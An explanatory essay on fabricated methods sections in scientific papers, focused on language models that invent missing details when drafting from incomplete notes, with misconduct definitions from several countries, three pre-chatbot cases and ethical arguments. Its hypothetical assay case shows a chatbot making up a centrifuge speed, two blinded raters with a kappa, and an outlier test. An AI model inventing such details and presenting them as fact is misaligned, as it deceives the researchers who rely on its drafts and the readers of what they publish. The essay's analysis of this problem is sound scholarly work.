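# Fabricated methods in scientific papers, and who answers for them when an AI drafted the text

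## What a methods section tells the reader, and what happens when a language model writes it

The methods section of a scientific paper describes what the authors studied, which instruments they used, the order in which they worked, and how they turned raw measurements into the numbers they report. Almost none of its readers were in the laboratory, so it is often the only account of the work they will see. A fabricated methodology presents as fact a research procedure that nobody carried out, or that the authors have no reason to believe anyone carried out. Researchers have always been able to make one up deliberately. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, they can also produce one by accident when they ask a language model (a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word) to write up incomplete notes.

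### What readers use it for

Many medical journals use the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Under its *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal*, authors should give enough detail that others with access to the data could reproduce the results, and enough about the statistics that a knowledgeable reader could judge whether the analysis suits the study. In general, the methods section should also include only what the authors knew when they wrote the study plan. A reader who finds a rule there for discarding measurements will therefore assume that the authors chose it before they saw which ones it would discard.

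How much detail readers need depends on what they want to do. Everyone needs an overview of the design and enough detail to judge the risk of bias, meaning the chance that the way researchers ran the study pushed the result in one direction. Fewer people need the bench-level detail for repeating the experiment, but *Shortcut citations in the methods section* (Standvoss, Kazezian and colleagues, 2024) points out that they are the people most likely to do the follow-up work. Systematic reviewers gather all the studies on a question and use the methods sections to decide how far to trust each one. A false sentence about how a trial assigned its patients can therefore give a weak trial too much weight in a review that doctors rely on.

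Real methods sections often omit details these readers need. Standvoss and colleagues cite a project that set out to replicate 193 experiments from prominent cancer papers and found that none of the papers gave enough detail to design and run the replication. When the project asked the original authors for the missing details, 41% were very or extremely helpful and 32% were unhelpful or never answered. In about half of the randomised trials covered by Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews in medicine, reviewers could not complete the risk-of-bias assessment on points such as how the trial generated its random sequence. Standvoss and colleagues also examined more than 750 papers themselves, and over 90% of these replaced a description with a citation to an earlier paper at least once. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees misconduct cases in health research, warns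 authors that one omitted or ambiguous step may doom someone else's attempt at replication.

Gaps in methods sections are common, and a language model that fills them with invented details makes the problem worse. If a paper gives no centrifuge speed, a reader who notices can write to the authors, try several speeds, or trust the result a little less, but a reader who finds a made-up speed has no reason to do any of this. Peer review offers limited protection because referees see the manuscript and not the laboratory. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* also reports that referees often do not critically review methods that appear in supplements or separate online files.

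### Who judges a false account

Research misconduct is the formal category for the most serious offences. US rules define it as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed with a specified degree of fault, while other countries define it differently. Questionable research practices fall short of good practice but don't meet the definition of misconduct. Honest mistakes belong to neither category. The Council of Science Editors' *Description of Research Misconduct*, a 2012 text for journal editors, treats negligence and deceit as central to misconduct. It excludes poor-quality research unless the investigators meant to deceive or disregarded the harm their subjects might suffer.

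A retraction is a journal's public notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper, which stays in the record with the notice attached. The reason may be fraud or an honest mistake, such as a mislabelled cell line. A retraction therefore does not establish misconduct, and a paper may involve misconduct without ever being retracted.

In the United States, the university or institute where the work took place usually judges the researcher first. It assesses the allegation, then holds an inquiry and, if the inquiry finds enough substance, a full investigation. ORI oversees these proceedings for research supported by the Public Health Service, including work funded by the National Institutes of Health. It can review the institution's findings and make its own. ORI (2016) said that it proposes sanctions, while its parent department, Health and Human Services, takes the final action and runs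 the appeals. ORI has no authority over a sociologist working on a private grant. On August 14, 2026, ORI released guidance for institutions whose proceedings involve generative AI, so it now expects such cases.

The Scandinavian countries give national bodies a larger role. According to Knut Jørgen Vie of the University of Oslo, Norway and Denmark in 2017, and Sweden in 2019, revised their laws in similar ways, so that national procedures cover some of the most egregious misconduct and institutions handle the rest. In Denmark, a complaint normally starts at the institution where the research took place, and the Danish Board on Research Misconduct handles the misconduct case. Sweden's central agency, the National Board for Assessment of Research Misconduct (Npof), has investigated cases since January 2020. According to *Country Report Sweden*, from the European Network of Research Integrity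 Offices (ENRIO), the legislator deliberately chose an agency over the institutions responsible for the research.

Journal editors can refuse, correct or retract a paper, but they cannot seize anyone's lab notebooks. When a dispute is about what happened in the lab, they mostly depend on the authors and their employer to tell them.

### How a model drafts the text

Authors already use language models on a large share of methods sections. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates that 54% of methods sections showed signs of model-assisted writing in December 2025, the lowest figure for any section of the paper. The estimate combines many words that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT appeared, tracked in about 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers. For example, "these" occurred in 50% of abstracts in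 December 2025, while the trend up to 2022 predicted 33%. By that trend, 67% of abstracts would have lacked the word, but only 50% did. If every abstract that a model touched contained "these", models must have touched 17/67, or about 25%, of abstracts to produce that rise. Some of those abstracts will lack the word, so the true share must be higher.

Other counts are lower. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran a commercial-style detector over submissions to ten cancer journals and flagged 10% of methods sections from 2024, compared with 29% in the word-frequency estimate for the same year. The detector almost never flagged text from before ChatGPT, so it may miss papers that a model only polished. Both figures measure exposure to the risk of fabrication, because neither technique can distinguish a section that a model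 wrote from scratch from one that it translated or tidied, and a tidied section can be entirely accurate.

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, based on all the text so far: the request, the pasted notes, and whatever it has already written. The software picks one, usually a likely one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probabilities come initially from pretraining, in which developers adjust the model until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of writing. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), that writing consists only of examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false.

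Suppose a language model has written "samples were centrifuged at" and the notes give no speed. In published papers, the next words are nearly always a speed that laboratories commonly use. Hardly any paper includes a statement that nobody wrote the speed down. The model is therefore likely to write a common speed, and the sentence looks exactly as it would if the speed were in the notes. Researchers call this a hallucination, meaning fluent, specific output with no basis in the source material or the world.

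Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show mathematically why pretrained models get isolated facts wrong. The models seldom make mistakes in spelling and grammar, because those patterns recur and can be learned. For isolated facts, in a simplified setting, the hallucination rate is at least roughly the fraction of them that appear exactly once in the training text, even if that text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The centrifuge speed in an unpublished experiment is harder still, because it does not appear in the training text at all. The model can get it only from the notes or another file it can open.

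A model could still leave a blank or ask for the missing detail. Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that the usual tests encourage guessing because they score "I don't know" as a wrong answer. OpenAI reports that on a set of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model scores two points higher if only correct answers count, even though it gave far more wrong ones. Training can therefore weaken a model's tendency to fill the gap.

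The guesses also tend to be precise. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare them to a student's bluffs on an exam, such as writing "September 30" when the honest answer would be "sometime in autumn". Readers expect that kind of precision in a methods section, which is partly why a bluff there is so hard to spot.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five language models, once in full and once with the key referent removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer in 33.7% of the incomplete cases. They answered the rest, and only 27 of those 471 answers named an assumption or mentioned that anything was missing. The 33.7% figure should not be applied to the drafting of papers, because the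 study used quiz questions, told the models to answer concisely, and tested models with downloadable weights, not the strongest available. But the behaviour is relevant to drafting, since the models usually answered without indicating that anything was missing.

### An invented case: 48 readings and incomplete notes

In a hypothetical case, a researcher has 48 readings from an assay, a lab test that measures the amount or activity of a substance in a sample. Her notes mention spinning the samples in a centrifuge but don't give the speed. One person scored the accompanying images, knowing which sample was which, and nobody tested for outliers. She pastes the notes and readings into a chatbot and asks for a methods section. In the chatbot's draft, the samples were spun at 4,000 rpm, two blinded raters scored the images with an agreement (kappa) of 0.87, and Grubbs' test determined which outliers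 to remove.

The speed matters mainly to someone repeating the work, who will set a centrifuge to it. A model could realistically supply such a figure. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave the model Kimi a laboratory notebook with passages marked as not fully written, and Kimi filled one of the gaps with the same speed, 4,000 rpm.

The sentence about the raters does more harm, because readers use it to judge bias. A rater who knows which samples had the treatment may see the effect she hopes for, and blinding is the usual protection. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

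$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agreed and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With one rater there is no agreement to measure, so 0.87 is not an inaccurate value of anything. It describes an event that did not take place, involving a second person who does not exist.

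Sadi and colleagues also had two raters, and their methods section reports 92.5% raw agreement on whether answers were correct and a kappa of 0.853, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 49% of items. The raters were not blind to which questions had something missing, because they could tell from the wording. On another measure, kappa was 0.498 at first, and the raters went back to the definitions and scored it again. A later check found 19 replies that both raters had marked wrong in the same way, against their own rules, so those labels were mistaken despite the high agreement. Readers can use all of these admissions, and a model would not supply them from general knowledge of how papers read, because they depend on what happened to those raters.

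Grubbs' test takes the reading furthest from the average, divides its distance from the average by the standard deviation, and treats the reading as an outlier if the result exceeds a threshold. For 48 readings, at the usual 5% level, the threshold is about 3.1. A reader who sees the test named will believe that the authors applied a rule for extreme values and dropped no reading merely because it was inconvenient. Anyone with the data could catch the error here by running the test on all 48 readings and comparing the result with the paper's analysis.

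The researcher may be able to judge two of the three claims from memory. She knows who scored the images, so she can see that the claim about two blinded raters is false, and she can judge the outlier test too if she did the analysis herself. But she can't tell from her notes how fast the samples spun. It may have been 4,000 rpm, but she has no basis for that number until she checks with whoever ran the centrifuge or finds a saved program on the machine. Nothing in the draft would alert her to this, because the invented sentences have the same tone and level of detail as the ones that came from her notebook.

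## What counts as inventing a method

A methodology is fabricated if it describes a procedure that nobody carried out, such as the scoring by two blinded raters in the assay draft, or one that the authors have no reason to believe anyone carried out, such as the spin at 4,000 rpm.

Without the second half, authors could defend almost any invented detail by pointing out that nobody can prove it false, and the defence would work best for those with the worst notes. Odd as it is, a sentence that may be true can still be fabricated, because readers assume that a figure in a methods section comes from a machine, a notebook or somebody's memory of the day, and this one came from what other laboratories usually do. It would still be fabricated if the researcher found the saved program a month after publication and it read 4,000 rpm, even though no reader would have been given the wrong speed.

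A researcher can have grounds for reporting a detail without a written record of it. If the laboratory's standard protocol gives 3,000 rpm and the technician remembers following it, the researcher has a decent reason to report 3,000 rpm. If the technician has misremembered, the reported speed is wrong but not invented. The popularity of 4,000 rpm in published papers is a much weaker reason to report that figure. It would justify writing that the speed was probably around 4,000 rpm, but the draft gives 4,000 rpm as the speed of this run.

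The definition leaves out what the authors knew or intended. According to the notes to Denmark's misconduct bill, in Folketingstidende's *Forslag til Lov om videnskabelig uredelighed m.v* (2017), Danish definitions of misconduct since 1992 have had an objective part, which describes the conduct, and a subjective part, which sets the degree of fault. An author can therefore publish a fabricated method without committing misconduct.

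### Conduct that resembles it

Authors often write a methods section from the study protocol. "Two raters will score the images" easily becomes "two raters scored the images", even if the second rater left the laboratory before scoring any. The authors have reported a fabricated method if they know this, but have made a mistake if they were elsewhere at the time and had good reason to think that the staff followed the protocol. The more reliably that laboratory follows its protocols, the better the reason.

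Authors who leave a step out make no claim about it, but reviewers may mark the study down for the omission. *Quality assessment of reporting of randomization, allocation concealment, and blinding* covers 3,159 randomised trials of traditional Chinese medicine. Only 12% had adequate randomisation methods, 19% had adequate blinding, and 3% had both along with adequate allocation concealment (keeping the people who enrol patients from knowing which group the next patient will join). The ratings were based on what the authors reported, so a properly randomised trial could fail because its authors never explained how they randomised it, and an invented description would have raised its score.

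Copying wording is a separate matter from inventing a method. Laboratories reuse the same sentences to describe the same procedure, and the US definition of plagiarism exempts limited use of nearly identical phrases for a commonly used methodology. That exemption only concerns credit for the wording, so it doesn't help authors who paste in a standard paragraph about a kit they never used.

No methods section includes everything that happened. Authors leave out the run they abandoned when the power failed, and they report a 30-minute incubation when the times varied between 28 and 33 minutes. Readers expect this tidying, and it is harmless as long as the steps took place and the smoothing would not change anyone's judgement of the study. It is no longer harmless when authors misreport an order of events that matters to readers, for example by looking at the readings, choosing a rule for discarding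 some of them, and then writing as if the rule had come first. Each step happened, but they have described a procedure that never took place, one in which the rule could not have been chosen to suit the data.

If a typing error turns the notebook's 400 rpm into 4,000 in the paper, the authors can correct it from the notebook. The speed the chatbot invented has no notebook entry. The two mistakes look identical on the published page, so a reader would have to ask for the notebook to tell them apart.

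Some researchers invent data openly, as a statistician might by generating 48 artificial readings to see how an outlier test behaves, and saying so. The Danish ministry had fields like statistics in mind when it added the word "undisclosed" to its expert committee's proposed definition of fabrication, because constructed data can be proper there. The same reasoning covers a draft in which the chatbot writes "4,000 rpm (typical value, please check)". The draft presents that speed as fact only if someone deletes the note.

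### Four official definitions

Part 93 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations is the US rule on misconduct in research supported by the Public Health Service. Institutions must follow its current version, HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), for allegations they receive on or after January 1, 2026. HHS revised the rule partly because of technological change, such as the use of AI to detect falsified images. Hinckley Allen's *Redline of Revisions to the PHS Policies on Research Misconduct*, a law firm's comparison with the 2005 text, shows that the definitions of fabrication and falsification stayed the same. Institutions that now handle cases involving generative AI, with help from ORI's 2026 guidance, therefore apply definitions written before chatbots could draft papers.

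*The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* (2023), from ALLEA, the federation of Europe's academies, covers all fields of research. The British equivalent is *The Concordat to Support Research Integrity* (2025), now in its third edition. Organisations had until April 2026 to meet its new expectations, according to *Concordat to support research integrity relaunch* (2025), a notice from the UK Committee on Research Integrity (UKCORI). Denmark has an Act of Parliament, *Lov om videnskabelig uredelighed m.v.*, available in Retsinformation, the state's legal database. The English wording of the Danish definitions below comes from the Danish Board on Research Misconduct.

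| | Fabrication | Falsification |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "making up data or results and recording or reporting them" | "manipulating research materials, equipment, or processes", or "changing or omitting data or results", with the effect that the research record misrepresents the research |
| Europe | "making up data or results and recording them as if they were real" | "manipulating research materials, equipment, images, or processes", or else "changing, omitting, or suppressing data or results without justification" |
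| United Kingdom | making up results, other outputs or "aspects of research, including documentation and participant consent", and presenting or recording them as real | "inappropriately manipulating and/or selecting research processes, materials, equipment, data, imagery and/or consents" |
| Denmark | "undisclosed construction of data or substitution with fictitious data" | "manipulation of research material, equipment or process", and also "changing or omitting data or results making the research misleading" |

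On a plain reading, the US definition of fabrication covers only invented data and results. A researcher who measured 48 samples and reports the readings accurately has not made up data, even if she invents an account of how the laboratory obtained them. The British definition is wider and includes forged consent forms, which are neither data nor results. It doesn't mention methods, but it covers aspects of the research, and it would be hard to argue that the way a study scored its images isn't one. *The Concordat to Support Research Integrity* also describes misconduct as falling short of its principles, and honesty in reporting methods and procedures is an example under the first principle. UKCORI's *The Concordat to Support Research Integrity and Generative AI* advises researchers who use these tools to pay extra attention to every example under that principle, because integrity problems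 may arise unintentionally.

The European wording looks as narrow as the American, and the narrow reading is probably the better one. A broader reading is possible because the preamble to ALLEA's code counts protocols, code, and research materials and methods among "research results". If the definition of fabrication uses the term in the same sense, an invented protocol is an invented result. But the preamble gives its list only for "this context", a passage about the quality and reliability of research, and the code later asks researchers to report "their results and methods", which would be a strange phrase if results already included methods. Even on the narrow reading, an invented method would breach the duty to report methods in a way that facilitates verification or replication. ALLEA treats breaches of its good practices as unacceptable and, in serious forms, open to sanction.

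Danish law has the shortest definition of fabrication but explains it in the most detail. In its notes to the bill, the ministry asked for a broad reading of "data" that includes primary material, measurements, records and results. It also wrote that misconduct can occur in a methods section even if it doesn't affect the paper's scientific message, because it can still damage the integrity of research. The University Post reported that the Danish board has since found fictitious information in a manuscript by Hans Bonde to be fabrication, though that case concerned references, not a methods section.

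### Whether falsification fills the gap in the US rule

The US definition of falsification requires both an act and an effect. The effect is that the research record misrepresents the research. A false methods section can easily do this, since the rule lists manuscripts and journal articles as examples of what the record may include. The act is harder to establish, because the researcher must have manipulated materials, equipment or processes, or changed or omitted data or results. Adjusting an instrument between the treated and untreated samples manipulates a process, but writing that two people scored the images when only one did doesn't change how they were scored.

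A more generous reader could say that giving a false account of a process is a way of manipulating it. This makes some sense, because the clause is meant to keep the record accurate, and it would be odd to find a researcher guilty of tampering with the scoring but not of lying about it. Danish law, which was modelled on the American definitions, gives this reading some support. The ministry wrote in its notes that the misleading part can be the presentation of the methods rather than the results. But that note is about the effect, and the Danish text still requires manipulation, or a change or omission of data or results, so it doesn't remove the difficulty in the American text.

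Whether the clause covers the authors therefore depends on what else they did. If they dropped three readings because they disliked them and then credited Grubbs' test, they omitted data and the false sentence helped to hide it, which is falsification under any interpretation. If they analysed all 48 readings and the sentence about the test had no bearing on the analysis, they changed no data, and the clause covers them only under the generous interpretation. The same goes for the blinded raters.

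The clause thus covers a false method that conceals something done to the data or materials, but it may not cover a case where only the description is false. Part 93 expressly leaves institutions free to deal with misconduct outside the federal definition, so a university whose own policy covers false descriptions can still act against the authors even if ORI would have no case.

The definition could be widened. Denmark had a wider one until 2017, which ended with "other serious breaches of good scientific practice". The attached list of examples included undisclosed, misleading uses of statistical methods, which might well have covered a false outlier test. The ministry proposed deleting the phrase because the old misconduct committees had found it difficult to decide which breaches were serious enough, and because critics thought it made Danish misconduct broader than other countries'.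 On this view, researchers should be able to know in advance what counts as misconduct. This is a strong argument against an open-ended phrase, but a weaker one against adding the word "methods", which is no vaguer than "results".

Deleting the phrase did not make the conduct acceptable, either. Danish institutions handle what falls short of misconduct as questionable research practice, which the Act defines by recognised standards, including the national code. The current edition, the Danish Agency for Higher Education and Science's *Danish Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* (2026), isn't legally binding in itself, but it calls for honesty in reporting methods as well as data and results. The ministry's notes give unintentional fabrication as an example of the more serious breaches institutions may have to handle.

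### The assay draft under each definition

If the researcher publishes the chatbot's draft unchanged and has the degree of fault each system requires, the systems classify the draft's four claims as follows.

| Claim in the draft | United States | United Kingdom | Europe | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa of 0.87 | Fabrication | Fabrication | Fabrication | Fabrication |
| Two blinded raters | Not fabrication on a plain reading; falsification is arguable | Fabrication | Breach of good practice; fabrication only if "results" includes methods | Probably fabrication |
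| Grubbs' test | Falsification if she dropped readings; otherwise as for the raters | Fabrication, and falsification too if she selected the data | Falsification if she dropped readings without justification; otherwise as for the raters | Falsification if dropping readings made the research misleading; otherwise arguable |
| 4,000 rpm | Probably outside both definitions | Fabrication by its wording, but perhaps too minor | As for the raters | Arguably fictitious data, but probably too minor |

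The kappa is the easy one. With only one rater there was nothing to calculate it from, so the number is an invented result.

The claim about two raters is harder to classify because it describes a false procedure and contains no figure. One could argue that it invents data, since two raters would have produced two sets of scores and readers will assume that the second set exists. The Danish notes use a broad sense of data, which supports that argument fairly well. Under the American definition it is a stretch, because nobody wrote down a single score for the imaginary rater. The question hardly matters in this draft, since the kappa in the same sentence is fabrication anyway. It would matter a good deal if the chatbot had left the kappa out, because the US rule would be much harder to apply even though readers would be just as wrong about the risk of bias.

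The speed is an unsupported detail. It could count as data if data includes a record of the machine's settings, but the more serious obstacle to calling it fabrication is that it may be too minor. The Danish Act excludes fabrication that had only minor significance for the planning, conduct or reporting of the research. A US finding of misconduct requires a significant departure from accepted practices, and the British text classes minor infractions as questionable research practices. Whether a wrong speed is minor depends on the experiment. If spinning too fast breaks open cells that the assay needs whole, the speed matters as much as the blinding.

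The definitions are also harder to apply if the speed turns out to be correct. The British and European definitions require that someone present or record the invention "as if" it were real, which is an awkward way to describe a figure that is real. The American phrase "making up" fits better, since a person can make up a number that happens to be true, but it applies only to data and results. None of the four texts clearly covers a lucky guess about a procedure.

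### Three cases that involved no chatbot

Long before AI models could draft papers, researchers described procedures that had not happened. Wu, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Randomized trials published in some Chinese journals*, searched a national database for trials on 20 common diseases, published from 1994 onwards, whose authors called them randomised, to find out how many had really allocated patients that way. According to a later paper, *A Retrospective Survey of Research Design and Statistical Analyses*, they interviewed the trials' authors and judged that only 207 of 2,235 trials were really randomised. That leaves 2,028 trials, or about 91%, with a false or unsupported claim about the feature that readers rely on most.

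The trials behind this finding may have reported real patients and outcomes but a false procedure, a combination that the US definition of fabrication misses. Some of the 2,028 may also have described a real method by the wrong name, as when a doctor puts every other patient in the treatment group and sincerely calls that random. This is plausible because *A Retrospective Survey of Research Design and Statistical Analyses* reports that Chinese clinicians generally had no concrete training in study design.

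Interviews are also an imperfect way to find out. *Quality of randomized controlled trials of new generation antidepressants and antipsychotics* describes telephone interviews about Chinese trials, in which authors often gave answers like "I don't remember clearly, but I suppose so." The interviewers sometimes had to offer a list of possible answers as hints, and they rated the vague cases as unclear. An author who can't remember whether the trial was randomised may have forgotten, or may have had no better grounds for the claim when writing the paper, and it is hard to tell which years later.

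Michael LaCour's survey was a more complete invention, if his critics are right. In December 2014 LaCour, a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a paper in *Science* with the political scientist Donald Green. It reported that a short doorstep conversation with a gay canvasser produced lasting support for same-sex marriage, as measured by repeated online surveys. David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow investigated after two of them tried a similar study and got far lower response rates. In May 2015 they reported in *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* that the survey firm they believed had done the work knew nothing of the project and denied being able to carry out many of the paper's recruitment procedures. The starting attitudes in the dataset also closely matched those in an existing national survey. The three researchers concluded that LaCour had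 probably not collected the data as the paper described.

If so, he made up both the method and the data, and all four definitions cover the case. But the retraction notice that *Science* published later that month rests mainly on false descriptions. The paper stated that respondents received cash for enrolling and for referring family and friends, but LaCour's lawyer confirmed that nobody had made such payments. The paper also made a false statement about who funded the work. The editors also mentioned the statistical irregularities and noted that LaCour had not produced the original data. LaCour did not agree to the retraction. The claim about payments was easier to settle than the data, because the editors could get an answer by asking, whereas testing the data required files that he did not supply.

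In the third case, the data were real and the false claim was about timing. John Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour* in November 2023. Four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects and then tried to replicate one another's findings. The authors credited the high success rate to rigorous practices, including preregistration, which means filing a dated plan of the hypotheses and analyses before seeing the data. They also stated that they had preregistered their own analyses in the paper. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer questioned this, and the journal retracted the paper in September 2024.

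According to the retraction notice, the authors had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title, although they said they had. The editors also concluded that the authors had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, misstated what the project was originally designed to test, and reported data and analyses incompletely. All the authors agreed to the retraction because their statements about preregistration for the project as a whole were incorrect, but they disputed the editors' other concerns. The notice does not accuse anyone of misconduct.

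The incorrect statements described a procedure that had not taken place, the filing of a plan for the overall analysis, so they fit the first half of the definition of fabricated methodology. Like the blinded raters, they would not count as fabrication under the US rule, because nobody made up a reading or a result. The British definition fits more easily, because the statements implied a document that didn't exist. In one respect the problem was unusually easy to catch, because a preregistration leaves a dated file in a public registry that outsiders could compare with the paper. The single rater in the assay example left no such file, so outsiders would have nothing to compare the published paper with.

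## Why inventing a method is wrong whatever wrote the sentence

The official definitions disagree about the false claim of two blinded raters, but the claim misleads readers equally in every country, so the reasons against publishing it can't depend on those definitions. There are at least four reasons, which don't all cover the same cases: the claim deceives readers, corrupts the evidence, harms people who act on it, and is unfair to researchers who did the work.

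### Readers have to take the authors' word

The argument from deception has three premises. A methods section tells readers what happened in the laboratory. Readers can seldom check this, so they have to take the authors' word. It is wrong to assure people of something they will rely on when you have no grounds for believing it.

Readers can't easily avoid depending on scientists' reports. Following the philosopher John Hardwig, Rolin points out in *Trust in Science* that one scientist often lacks the time or money to gather and analyse the evidence alone. Members of a research team therefore depend on each other's reports, and outside readers depend on them even more because they can't easily question the team.

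An author less obviously deceives anyone if the invented detail happens to be correct, or if she never noticed that the chatbot had invented it. De Winter and Kosolosky's definition in *The epistemic integrity of scientific research* covers both cases. A statement is deceptive to someone if the speaker presents it as true and either it is false or the listener can legitimately infer something false from it. A correct guess at the speed is deceptive because readers will infer that somebody in the laboratory knew it. It doesn't matter whether the author noticed the invention, because the definition doesn't refer to the speaker's intentions.

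That doesn't yet make the author's conduct wrong, and De Winter and Kosolosky deliberately set the moral question aside. A careful scientist whose technician lies to her about the speed will also publish a deceptive statement, but few people would say that she has wronged her readers, because she had grounds for what she wrote. The researcher who publishes the chatbot's figure has no such grounds, which is why the argument needs its third premise.

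In *Science Without Trust*, Edouard Machery (2025) rejects the idea that scientists have to trust each other, and he distinguishes trust from reliance. Trusting a colleague's report means believing and acting on the assumption that she has good reasons for it. Relying on it means assuming only that she can have good reasons and is trying to. Baseball managers rely on their best hitters without trusting them to get a hit, since even the best fail more often than not. If readers should treat a methods section the same way, as something that might well be right, then an author who invents part of it seems to betray nobody, because nobody should have believed it outright.

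But an author who makes up a speed, or prints one without asking where it came from, is not trying to base her report on good reasons, so she also lets down readers who merely rely on her. Machery also says that reliance is justified only if it rests on genuine signs of competence and good intentions. The methods section is one of the few such signs available to a distant reader. Competent people blind their raters, so an author who invents the blinding gives readers false evidence of her competence.

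Machery's own example shows that readers are much less able than colleagues to check a researcher's work. The head of a laboratory discovered that a postdoctoral researcher had been making up data, and admitted that she had stopped reviewing his original data after his exciting early results. She could have gone back to his files at any time. Readers of a published paper usually can't, so they need the description to be honest whether they trust it or rely on it.

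### The same data can be weaker evidence

An invented method can also mislead readers about how strong the evidence is, even if every measurement in the paper is accurate. A positive result supports a hypothesis only if that result is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Readers use the methods section to judge these two likelihoods.

Suppose the assay tests whether a treatment works, and before the experiment the odds that it does are 1 to 4, a probability of 0.2. The study has a power of 0.8, meaning an 80% chance of a positive result if the treatment works. With blinded scoring, the false-positive rate is 0.05, so a treatment that does nothing still has a 5% chance of a positive result. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a positive result:

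$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{\text{power}}{\text{false-positive rate}} = \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{0.8}{0.05} = 4$$

Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 0.80. Suppose instead the rater knew which samples were treated, and her hopes raised the false-positive rate to 0.25. The same 48 readings then give odds of 0.8 to 1, a probability of 0.44. A reader who believes the sentence about blinding thinks the treatment probably works, when on this evidence it probably doesn't.

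The difference is easier to see if 1,000 treatments go through the same test and 200 of them work.

| Scoring | False-positive rate | True positives | False positives | Probability that a treatment with a positive result works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 0.05 | 160 | 40 | 0.80 |
| Unblinded | 0.25 | 160 | 200 | 0.44 |
| Paper doesn't say, and the reader thinks either equally likely | 0.15 | 160 | 120 | 0.57 |

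The last row shows what the paper would have lost by honestly leaving the gap. For simplicity, the example keeps the power at 0.8 throughout, although a hopeful rater may also find more of the real effects. Even if she found all of them, the probability would rise only from 0.44 to 0.50.

The jump from 0.05 to 0.25 is an illustration; research on blinding mostly measures the size of reported effects instead. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* compared 83 pairs of otherwise similar experiments, one blind and one not. The non-blind experiment reported an effect 0.55 standard deviations larger on average, and had the larger effect in 63% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Earlier reviews of clinical trials, cited in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, estimated that unblinded assessment exaggerated effects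 by 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome.

Other reviews found much less. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found almost no average difference when it pooled objective and subjective outcomes, but clear exaggeration for subjective outcomes alone. *The impact of blinding on trial results* concludes that trials without blinded assessors may overestimate benefits, but rates the certainty of its main comparison as low. Results from animal studies are also mixed. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* reports that unblinded assessment raised the average effect by about 40% in animal models of multiple sclerosis. *The Need for Randomization in Animal Trials* found no overall difference across 7,140 comparisons, but a small one for neurobehavioural outcomes.

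Blinding probably matters where someone has to use judgement, such as when scoring images by eye. If a machine had read the assay, the false claim would have changed the probability very little, and the case against it would rest mainly on deception. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* notes that no analytical technique can reliably correct for the bias of an unblinded rater afterwards, so where judgement is involved, a reader who has the 48 readings still can't work out what a blinded rater would have scored.

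### If the results are true anyway

The researcher might answer that the treatment does work. If properly blinded studies later confirm this, her false sentence will have led readers to a true belief sooner than an honest sentence would have.

De Winter and Kosolosky discuss a fictional Dr Smith, who makes up data and reports that a drug doesn't increase the risk of heart failure. Even if the drug is safe, readers will wrongly infer that empirical research has shown it to be safe. In the assay case there was some research, so readers are less badly misled, but they still wrongly believe that a blinded experiment supports the treatment. They will also give the result too much weight against other studies, including any that found no effect. And when the researcher wrote the sentence, her evidence justified a probability of 0.44 that the treatment worked, so she was lucky that it did.

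She may have felt sure, which makes the excuse dangerous. Bright (2016), in *On fraud*, models scholars who each receive a private signal from nature about the answer to a question and then publicly announce an answer. Some care only about credit, and others only about the community reaching the truth. Bright shows that the truth-seekers can also have a reason to misreport. If a scholar distrusts her own experiment and expects her announcement to tip the consensus, she may do best by announcing the answer she already believed.

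The model covers misreported results, but the same temptation applies to methods. A researcher who is certain that the treatment works may worry that a single unblinded rater will look weak. She can justify reporting two blinded raters by telling herself that they would have agreed with her. If many researchers reason like this, the literature will present what they believed before their experiments as evidence. The honest alternative is to describe the scoring as it happened and argue in the discussion that the treatment works regardless.

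### People who act on the description

The argument from harm starts with readers who repeat a procedure, build on it, or treat patients partly because of it. If the description is invented, they may suffer harms they had no chance to weigh. The moral premise is that it is wrong to expose people to such harms without their knowledge in order to avoid checking or admitting a gap.

A researcher who spins fragile cells at the invented 4,000 rpm and gets nothing usable will probably look for a mistake in her own work first, since the paper gives the speed without any sign of doubt. *AI-Generated Scientific Papers*, a 2026 opinion piece, lists wasted replication attempts among the harms of fabricated work, along with misdirected research fields and damage to patients. It argues that these harms occur but doesn't measure them.

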